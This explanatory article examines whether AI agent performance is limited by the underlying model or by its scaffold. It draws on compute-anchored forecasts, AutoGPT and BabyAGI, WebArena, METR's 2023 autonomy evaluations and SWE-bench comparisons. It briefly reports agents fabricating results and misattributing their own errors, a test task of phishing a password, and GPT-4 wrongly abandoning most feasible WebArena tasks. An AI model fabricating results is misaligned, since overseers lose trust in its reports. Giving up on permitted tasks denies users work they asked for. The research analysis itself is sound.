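# Evidence that AI agent performance is limited by the underlying model

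## Models, scaffolds and forecasts based on training compute

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, acting on a computer or some other environment and using the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents have two parts. One is a neural network, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The other is ordinary software around the network, which developers call a scaffold or a harness. The scaffold supplies the instructions, connects the tools, keeps a record of the work so far and ends the run. Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's performance comes from each part, and a common view is that most of it comes from the model.

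Some well-known forecasts of advanced AI start from the amount of computation needed to train one very capable model. This makes sense if the model largely determines what an agent can do. But if a few months of programming around an existing model can substitute for a much larger training run, these forecasts will tend to predict advanced AI too late.

The underlying model is the network after all its training, including whatever follows pretraining on a large body of text. People in this debate often call it the "base model", a term that elsewhere means a network that has only been pretrained.

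### How an agent runs

For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a function that applies discounts in a shop's software, because a test of that function fails. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text that will go to the model. It contains general instructions, a description of the available tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the programmer's request. The model returns a short text command to run the tests. The scaffold recognises this as a tool call, runs the tests in a sealed-off copy of the project and captures the output, which shows that a 10% discount on a price of 100 gave 10 instead of the expected 90.

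The scaffold adds that output to the context and calls the model again. The model outputs a request for the file with the pricing code, and the scaffold adds the file to the context. On the next turn, the model outputs an edit that replaces "price times rate" with "price times one minus rate", and the scaffold writes the change to disk. The model then requests another test run, the test passes, and the model outputs a message that the job is finished. A rule in the scaffold ends the run when the model outputs that message. Other rules would have ended it anyway after a set number of turns, an hour, or a few dollars of spending.

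The model in this example does not access files directly, and the only information carried from one call to the next is what the scaffold puts back into the context. This makes it hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. If the scaffold had cut the test output to its first few lines, the expected value of 90 might have been lost, and even a very good model would have had to guess. The run would have ended with the same failing test if the model had misread a complete error message.

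*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines the scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T, that run in a loop with the model. C builds a context c = C(s) from the current state s of the run, and the model produces an action a, drawn from its distribution of responses to c. U executes a, collects the observation and updates the state. T then checks the state to decide whether to stop or repeat the loop. The agent consists of the model and the scaffold, and a benchmark score measures the two together.

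### ReAct and fuller scaffolds

The simplest loop in wide use is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model cycle through thoughts, actions and observations. A thought, such as a plan, a note of what the last search found, or a correction, only adds text to the context, where it can help with the next step. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The scaffold was little more than a prompt with six worked examples, a simple Wikipedia interface and a limit of seven steps.

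ReAct's gains were uneven across tests. Using ReAct, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. That was better than the 25.7% it scored with actions but no thoughts, but slightly worse than the 29.4% it scored when it reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% and reasoning alone scored 56.3%. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points.

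Yao and colleagues also read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs. They attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Some of the reasoning errors came from combining the model with the scaffold, since such errors made up only 16% of failures when the same model reasoned without the loop. The researchers suspected that the rigid format made the model reason worse.

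*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questions even the clear successes. It argues that the gains in ALFWorld came mostly from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and that alternating thoughts with actions contributed little. If that is right, part of the improvement credited to a better control loop came from the choice of examples.

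Newer scaffolds do much more. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide a scaffold's work into six responsibilities: what the model observes, what goes into its context, how control passes from step to step, which actions are possible, where the state of the work is stored, and how the system checks and constrains the result. For the pricing bug, a fuller scaffold might summarise old turns when the context fills up, display a running plan on every turn, and reject "finished" until the whole test suite passes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also count other techniques as scaffolding, such as taking several attempts and keeping the majority answer, asking the model to criticise its own draft, and calling other models. Many of these use extra inference compute, the computation used when a trained model runs, so a fuller scaffold sometimes scores better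 only because it uses more compute.

The boundary between model and scaffold also shifts, because developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which earlier systems relied on the surrounding software to do. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company such as Anthropic gains from training its Claude models inside its own Claude Code scaffold and adjusting each to fit the other. Anything a model learns this way counts as part of the underlying model, even though it was trained inside a scaffold.

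### Forecasting from training compute

Compute-anchored forecasting predicts when an AI capability will arrive by estimating how much training compute it needs and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Suppose that a capability needs a training run of 10³² FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and that the largest run anyone can afford in 2025 is 10²⁶ FLOP, a million times less. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the best-known forecast of this kind assumes that spending on the largest runs doubles every two years after 2025, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. If the figure for algorithms is two and a half years, the three trends together produce growth of roughly 2.5 times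 a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 15 years, and the capability arrives around 2040. If the requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP instead, it arrives around 2047. Each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the capability by about two and a half years.

The forecast in question is Ajeya Cotra's, written in 2020 when she was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It replaces single numbers with probability distributions and puts ceilings on the trends, so that spending, for instance, cannot pass 1% of the largest economy's output. The hard part is the first link in the chain, the compute required, and here Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a reference point. Her main estimates come from this formula:

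training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs while processing as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for training data grows with the size of a network. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years plausible, which puts the median requirement anywhere from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. If a scaffold could get a model trained only on short problems to do work that lasts for months, the low end of that range would be the relevant one.

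Cotra estimated what it would take to train a single "transformative model" that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured this change by economic growth. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), she described it as growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her median date for such a model was about 2050.

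Cotra told Filan that the single model was a proxy, chosen because it was concrete enough to put a number on, and she did not claim that only one model could be involved. Transformative AI might arrive sooner if several specialised models and some hand-written code did the job together, or later if data and training environments ran short. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes goes further and describes a future in which some combination of AIs is enough and no "master run" takes place. A later forecast from Epoch AI drops the brain as its reference point but, like Cotra's, combines investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement.

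Forecasts based on training compute implicitly assume that compute limits models and that models limit the systems people build from them. There is reasonable evidence for the first assumption. Epoch AI points out that many machine learning designs dated back decades but became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them, and that performance improves regularly with scale. This evidence doesn't establish how tightly a given model limits an agent.

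### Three meanings of "the model is the bottleneck"

People who call the model the bottleneck may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say that agent performance is limited by the underlying model may mean that no scaffold works below some level of model capability. They may mean that differences between models explain most of the differences in agents' scores. Or they may mean that, for somebody who already has a working agent, a better model helps more than a better scaffold.

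An invented example shows how these can differ. Three models each run in two scaffolds, and the figures are the percentages of tasks each model completes in each scaffold.

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 0 |
| Middle model | 40 | 70 |
| Strong model | 45 | 75 |

The weak model fails in both scaffolds, so a minimum level of model capability is necessary. The model also accounts for 83% of the variation in these six scores under a standard decomposition. But a team running the middle model in the plain scaffold would gain 30 points by adopting the elaborate scaffold and only 5 by switching to the strong model.

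Dropping the weak model from the comparison cuts the model's share of the variation from 83% to 3%, although no agent has got any better or worse. The share depends on which models and scaffolds researchers choose to test, so including a few old or small models can make the model look decisive. Testing the marginal claim requires a common unit, such as money or months of work, for comparing "a better model" with "a better scaffold".

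Real results also show a floor, but it depends on the kind of task and how it is marked, as well as on the model. Wang and colleagues ran Gemma4-26B, a fairly small open model, on medical tasks. In each of four scaffolds (ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex), it completed at most 1% of long clinical data jobs, such as finding every suitable trial among hundreds of candidates. In the same scaffolds, it scored from 49% to 77% on questions about long patient histories. The data jobs were marked pass or fail, but on those that had a reference list of correct items, the model still found between 20% and 32% of the items.

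A small amount of further training can teach a model to use a scaffold that it handles poorly when only prompted. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, to use the ReAct loop, ReAct performed worst of the four methods they tried. After further training on just 3,000 successful runs, it performed best, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. This supports the idea that the model was the obstacle. It also makes capability harder to infer from the size of a training run, because a small amount of the right training outweighed a nearly eightfold difference in parameters.

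A forecast based on training compute depends mainly on the assumption that no scaffold can get transformative work out of a model much less capable than Cotra's transformative model. If that is true, the compute needed to train her model is the right quantity to extrapolate. If the minimum capability required is well below that level, a scaffold could get transformative work out of a weaker model.

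### The case for the model

Three arguments support the view that the model sets agent performance. The oldest dates from 2023, when programmers ran the best language models of the day in autonomous loops, most famously AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These agents rarely finished anything substantial, while agents built on later models did much better. If the early loops were sound, the agents failed because their models were not capable enough. That would be evidence that agents need a minimum level of model capability, but it would not show how much scaffolds matter above that level.

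Another argument is that improving scaffolds brings diminishing returns. Elaborate scaffolds did things that weak models could not, such as keeping to a plan or noticing an error, and a model that can do these things unaided has less to gain from them. Because the argument is about the added gain from a more elaborate scaffold, testing it requires running old and new models in the same two scaffolds, one simple and one elaborate, and checking whether the performance gap between the scaffolds is smaller for the new models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that future models will not need advanced scaffolds, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will matter at least as much as they do now.

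The remaining argument, and the one most people find persuasive, is that scores on agent benchmarks rise with each new generation of models. This trend clearly supports the variance claim only if the scaffold was held fixed. Developers improve their scaffolds over the same months, and some train new models inside them, so the higher scores may reflect those changes as well as a better model.

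## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

The oldest argument that the underlying model limits agent performance rests on two open-source programs from the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on 3 April. Both programs called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal that the user entered once. Neither involved any new training, so whatever they added to GPT-4 came from the scaffold.

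### How the programs worked

BabyAGI was the simpler of the two, at about 100 lines of Python according to noze's *BabyAGI*. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The program then cycled through three kinds of call to the model, which Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes as execution, creation and prioritisation.

Suppose the objective is a meal plan for the week and the first task is to research healthy meals. In the execution call, the model receives the objective, the task and any related earlier results, and returns text. The program saves that text in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that a search can find passages with similar meanings. In the creation call, the model receives the result and proposes further tasks, such as writing a recipe for each dinner. In the prioritisation call, it returns the whole task list in a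 new order, and the program takes the task at the top. The cycle ends when the list is empty, but the design doesn't ensure that the list gets shorter, since every finished task can add several new ones.

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI didn't execute its own responses, so it could only write about its tasks. Other developers soon built versions that could use the internet.

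AutoGPT had tools from the start. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Chen read the code for *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the venture capital firm Sequoia, and found a modified ReAct loop. On each turn the model returned a structured record with a "thoughts" field and a next command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. A second call could ask the model whether the proposed action was good and why. After running the command, the scaffold paused for the user's input.

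The developers of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, reimplemented parts of AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Their *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* explains how the two programs differed from ReAct. Long runs produced too much history to send to the model in full, so both programs searched a vector database for the earlier steps that looked most relevant. BabyAGI also planned a sequence of tasks and revised it after each result, whereas AutoGPT chose one action at a time.

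### What users found

In under a month, AutoGPT collected more than 100,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. Chen noted that it had overtaken Python in stars. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering".

Finished work was much rarer. *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 commentary, reported complaints that agents lost focus and that users had to watch them in case they got caught in a loop, but predicted that the loops would be easy to fix. In Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes an early reviewer whose copy of BabyAGI "kept changing task number one instead of moving on to task number two". GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes complete a few of them, but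 it often failed to correct an early mistake, which led to more. By the end of 2023, Lee writes, most people had given up on both programs.

Chen gives two examples of how runs went wrong. An agent planning a child's birthday party tried to open a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", which didn't exist. Another agent got an authorisation error when it tried to fetch a tweet, and didn't identify logging in as a possible fix.

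Failed runs were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input (roughly 750 words) and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A step with 6,000 tokens of context and a 500-token reply therefore cost about 21 cents, and 50 such steps cost more than $10, whether or not the agent made any progress. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk these agents posed.

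### Scores from 2023

Researchers began testing agents like these within months. The scores are now outdated, but they are better evidence of why the agents failed than anecdotes are.

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), Yang, Yue and He ran four models in the same AutoGPT-style loop. They tested the models on 50 shopping requests from WebShop, a simulated online store, and 134 games from ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. For comparison, they included small models that other researchers had trained on each task to imitate successful runs.

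| | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the loop | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in the loop | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in the loop | 0% | 0% |
| Small models trained on the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

This is good evidence that the model mattered, because the loop stayed the same. Vicuna, an open model, scored nothing because it couldn't produce replies in the format the loop required, which clearly shows that the loop needed a minimum level of capability from the model. But the scaffold mattered too. When the loop also showed GPT-3.5 five suggestions from the small trained model at each step, its WebShop score rose from 12% to 23%, almost level with GPT-4 on its own. On ALFWorld, however, a single suggestion at each step made GPT-3.5 worse.

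Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system for *WebArena*, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. GPT-4's score depended heavily on an instruction in the original prompt to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. Removing it raised the score by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 3-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 under the original prompt. The same change lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.75% to 6.16%, mainly because it stopped recognising impossible tasks.

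AutoGPT scored hardly better than its underlying model, GPT-4, on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that are easy for people but take several steps of searching, reading or calculating. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reported scores of 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins, which let it browse the web and run code. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent framework, gives 4% for GPT-4 alone and 5% for AutoGPT. The 15% is generous because the researchers picked suitable plugins for each question by hand, but it still shows that the same model did much better with well-chosen tools than in AutoGPT's loop. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, called AutoGPT's results disappointing and suspected that its prompts and settings were the cause. By 2025, newer models in a general-purpose scaffold reached 64.8% on GAIA's public questions, according to *Holistic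 Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, gives the most detailed record of failures. The group built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to training a language model to handle longer text. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. No agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture. The agents made up results, blamed their credentials when the fault was in their code, and repeated commands that had already failed. One agent got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to finish.

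### How errors compound

Small error rates greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and each step independently succeeds with the same probability p. The chance of finishing is p⁵⁰, which is about 8% if p is 0.95 and about 61% if p is 0.99. An agent has an even chance of getting through about 13 steps at the lower rate and about 69 at the higher one.

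A modest improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. Someone who saw only whether tasks were finished would think that the first agent basically didn't work and the second did, even though they differ on only four steps in every hundred.

Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any harm, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with p = 0.95 that repairs four out of five mistakes is as reliable as one with p = 0.99. A better model might make those repairs by reading error messages properly. A better scaffold could also make some of them, for instance by checking that a file exists before accepting a command to read it, or by refusing to run the same failed command a third time. The arithmetic explains why long tasks failed in 2023, but it doesn't show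 whether the model or the scaffold was responsible.

In practice, an agent's mistakes aren't independent, because they stay in the context and affect later steps. In one of Kinniment and colleagues' runs, the agent had to obtain a consenting Harvard student's password with a phishing email. The main agent handed the background research to a subagent, a fresh copy of the model with an empty context, and didn't mention Harvard. The subagent researched a different person with the same name, and the main agent based its email on the wrong person's life. One could blame the model for not mentioning Harvard, or the scaffold for starting the subagent with no context.

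### Rival explanations

Weakness in the model is the most natural explanation for many of these failures. An agent that responds to an error by repeating the command has the information it needs but doesn't use it. Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld results fit this explanation well, since replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same loop raised the score more than sixfold.

Karpathy instead pointed to the limited context window, the maximum text a model can take in at once. An agent that can't see its earlier attempts may well repeat them, and a search for similar passages is a poor substitute for a complete log. LangChain's developers also noticed that agents on long tasks sometimes forgot the objective after a few steps. But short windows can't fully explain these failures. Two of Kinniment and colleagues' GPT-4 agents had a window of 32,000 tokens, and the one built on Claude had 100,000, several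 times what GPT-4 normally offered at the time. These agents still got stuck, often on problems they had met only a few steps earlier.

Chen put much of the blame on tools. Web pages were too long for the context, many needed a real browser to display properly, and AutoGPT's ability to write and run arbitrary code got it stuck more often than it helped. He mostly wanted better scaffolds, with improved browsing, checks on commands and a more careful choice of which actions to allow, but he also thought agents would not truly work until models improved. In Kinniment and colleagues' tests, human overseers stepped in when a tool misbehaved. In one case they worked around a browser fault, and the agent still failed.

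Later work on WebArena gives stronger evidence that the scaffold matters. A results table in *WebOperator* (2025) lists a basic GPT-4 agent at 15.0%, close to the original result, and a GPT-4 agent with the AWM scaffold at 35.5%. It lists another scaffold, AgentOccam, at 45.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model that may account for some of that last gain. Still, GPT-4 was evidently capable of far more on these websites than anyone achieved with it in the summer of 2023.

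The remaining explanation is that GPT-4 lacked the right training, which is different from being weak in general. It had learned mostly by predicting the next piece of text in documents people had written. Few of those documents would have recorded someone working through a long computer task, making mistakes and recovering from them.

### Training on multi-step tasks

Lee makes the fullest case for this explanation in his Understanding AI article, which Ars Technica republished as *How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion*. He starts with an experiment that the computer scientist Stephane Ross began around 2009. Ross recorded himself playing a racing game and trained a neural network to copy his steering. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to one side and fell off the track. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so his recordings contained hardly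 any examples of how to get back to it. Each small error took the network further from the situations in its training data, which made the next error more likely.

Ross fixed the problem by letting the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used at each moment, then retraining it on those corrections. After a few laps, it stayed on the track. Lee thinks AutoGPT and BabyAGI failed in a similar way to the network before retraining, because each extra step gave GPT-4 another chance to drift away from familiar text.

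People can't correct a language model by hand in every situation it might face. Reinforcement learning avoids the need by letting the model attempt a problem many times and strengthening whatever led to success, as judged by software or another model. Lee reports that AI companies spent most of their computing power on pretraining before 2024, then moved a growing share to later stages, including reinforcement learning. He also cites a 2025 experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. As training continued, models that learned by imitation got worse at unfamiliar problems, while models that learned by reinforcement did almost as well on them as on familiar ones.

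The results from 2023 give this account some support. The small ALFWorld model in Yang and colleagues' comparison was trained with Ross's method and scored about four times as high as GPT-3.5 in the AutoGPT loop. But GPT-4 beat it without special training on the game, so greater general capability could make up for the missing practice, at least on short household tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also compared the released GPT-4 with an earlier version that had received less fine-tuning, and the released model completed a few more tasks. OpenAI intended the extra fine-tuning to make the model helpful and harmless, not more autonomous. The earlier version also had a shorter context window, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

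Lee's evidence that better models made agents possible is stronger than his evidence that reinforcement learning made the models better. His best example is Bolt.new, a tool that builds an app from a written request. Eric Simons, whose company makes Bolt.new, said the company tried to build something similar in early 2024 but gave up because the models' code wasn't accurate enough. When new models came out in the middle of that year, it tried again and succeeded. This is close to a test in which only the model changed, but it relies on an executive's recollection. The early problem was also inaccurate code, which isn't the same as losing track of a long task. Lee's evidence for reinforcement learning is mostly that the models improved as companies changed how they trained them, but other things about the models were changing too.

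### Simple loops with newer models

By 2025, a coding agent of about a hundred lines, no longer than BabyAGI, could fix real bugs in large software projects when it ran on a recent model. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents in 2023 failed because their loops were too simple.

The scaffolds of 2023 may still have been part of the problem. A short program can be badly designed, and the later coding agent differed from AutoGPT in more than its model. It had a narrower job, in an environment where commands return clear text and tests can expose mistakes. The WebArena results also suggest that better scaffolds could have helped GPT-4 complete some of the tasks it failed. The later agent's success with a newer model is no evidence that better scaffolds would have failed.

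AutoGPT's failure alone can't show whether the model or the scaffold was the limit, because it involved only one combination of the two. Separating their effects would take at least two more runs, one with a newer model in the original AutoGPT code and one with the original GPT-4 in a modern scaffold. Even those runs wouldn't show how much of any improvement from the newer model came from more pretraining, a longer context window or practice at multi-step tasks.

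Forecasts based on training compute depend heavily on which of these made the difference. If agents needed a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4's, the failures of 2023 are evidence that useful autonomy requires a lot of compute. If GPT-4 mainly lacked training on agent tasks, the model was still the limit, but a comparatively small amount of extra training might have been enough. Yao and colleagues' result with 3,000 successful runs makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

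## SWE-bench: whether gains from scaffolds shrink as models improve

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix bugs in real software. It has the longest public record of different models running in different scaffolds, so it is a natural place to check whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. A team based mainly at Princeton University released it in October 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 Python projects. For each task, the system receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the developers addressed that issue, and it has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code.

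The system has no access to the tests that determine its score. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and are included to catch patches that break something else. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. Most published scores are now for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected for clear descriptions and fair tests.

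### From retrieval to a hundred-line agent

In the earliest systems, a search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model had one chance to write a patch. Claude 2, the best model the Princeton team tried, solved about 2% of the tasks this way.

In 2024 members of the same team released SWE-agent, which let a model explore a project through commands designed for it. Its file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks with SWE-agent, up from 1.3% with retrieval. Guo and colleagues credit this work with the first experimental evidence that redesigning the interface can substantially improve SWE-bench results without changing the model. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with retrieval, 11% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18% with SWE-agent's commands, so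 slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting the model work in a loop with a shell.

The OpenHands scaffold gave the model a shell, an editor and a web browser. Agentless replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed procedure: the model locates the fault and writes several candidate patches, and tests help to choose among them. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in a later version of Agentless. Some of that 15.6-point difference probably comes from extra inference compute, since Agentless had several patches to choose from.

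In 2025, the SWE-agent developers released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly a hundred lines of Python that gives the model a single tool for running shell commands and sends the whole history with every call. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks using this scaffold, Claude 4 Sonnet 64.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%. Anthropic released these models between February and November 2025, so newer models added 24 points in nine months with hardly any scaffold.

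### A narrowing gap

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects leaderboard results for Claude models that had run in both mini-SWE-agent and a fuller scaffold. The leaderboard lists one of the fuller scaffolds only as "Tools". The last column below shows each gain divided by the percentage of tasks the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

| Fuller scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
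|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

Every fuller scaffold helped the newer models less than the older ones. But different people submitted these results at different times, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They ranked five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models from weak to strong within each family, then ran all ten in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full open-source product with dedicated tools for searching and editing files. They used 300 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench that requires larger code changes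 and covers several programming languages.

Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was very small with the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, larger with the middle models, and almost gone with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%).

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex scaffold, and that a still better model no longer needs it. The records of the models' actions fit this fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 made about eight tool calls per task in OpenCode, whereas the three strongest DeepSeek models averaged between 70 and 101. If this pattern is general, the benefit of a scaffold rises and then falls as models improve, and a study that starts with middling models will show only the fall.

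### Ceilings and training

The gap could shrink simply because an agent that already solves 65% of the tasks has less left to gain than one that solves 53%. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this ceiling effect by showing the share of failures removed. For the Tools entry, that share barely changes between the two Sonnet models, so the ceiling accounts for nearly all of the decline in the gap between them. For OpenHands and SWE-agent, the share falls by more than two fifths, which a ceiling doesn't easily explain.

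SWE-bench Pro is better evidence against a simple ceiling effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about a third of the sample in either scaffold. Even if 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, as an OpenAI audit estimated, OpenCode could still have scored much higher.

Another explanation is that developers have trained recent models on this kind of work. Issue repair has had years of attention, and Hu and colleagues think task-specific training may have made models less dependent on the scaffold. Models may also have memorised the fixes, which are public along with the tasks. A model trained on a fix could reproduce it in any scaffold, so gaps between scaffolds would shrink even if the model had become no better at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

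Tests of separate components suggest that models now do some of the work scaffolds used to do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied planning, tools and context management within one scaffold, using four models on SWE-bench Verified and a command-line benchmark. An explicit plan made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mainly reduced cost. Dedicated tools helped models that were poor at shell commands, but models that were good at them did about as well with the shell alone, at much lower cost.

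### Larger tasks

Hu and colleagues found that the gap was large on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that strong models still benefit from scaffolds on some tasks. They ran the same ten models on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch while it experiments with a working copy, and on GitTaskBench, which has 54 open-ended jobs that use existing code.

On ProgramBench, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began partway up each family, at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Weaker models gained nothing reliable from the extra machinery on either benchmark. A further run on all 200 ProgramBench tasks gave these scores for the strongest model in each family:

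| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

On ProgramBench, OpenCode leads mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, its lead with the same models is only 2.7 and 0.6 points. General capability can't explain the difference, because the models are the same, and neither can a ceiling, because the scores on both benchmarks are far from 100. The remaining explanations are the nature of the tasks and how much practice the models have had with them. The experiment can't separate these two, since ProgramBench is both newer and much bigger than SWE-bench. The step limit may also have favoured OpenCode, because the researchers cut it from 1,000 to 300 on ProgramBench to save money, and mini-SWE-agent usually gets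 less done in a step. However, mini-SWE-agent averaged only 104 and 142 steps with these two models, so the limit probably affected a minority of tasks.

NanoHarness is mini-SWE-agent plus five components that Hu and colleagues could switch on separately. Dedicated file tools added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. Compressing the history cut input tokens by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.8 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later.

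The useful components mostly changed how the agent explored. When Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild jq, a program for processing data files, it ran the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, it explored too little in mini-SWE-agent, running the original only three times and passing 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%. A strong model in 2026 could still manage its time badly on a long task, and a scaffold could still correct that.

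### How much a rerun changes

An agent's results vary from run to run, and most comparisons of scaffolds don't measure how much of the difference between scaffolds comes from this variation. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes, as did switching scaffolds, while switching models changed 26%.

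Four of the models also ran on 445 easier tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points, with 90% confidence. On average across the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. On some models, the scaffold affected cost far more than success. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

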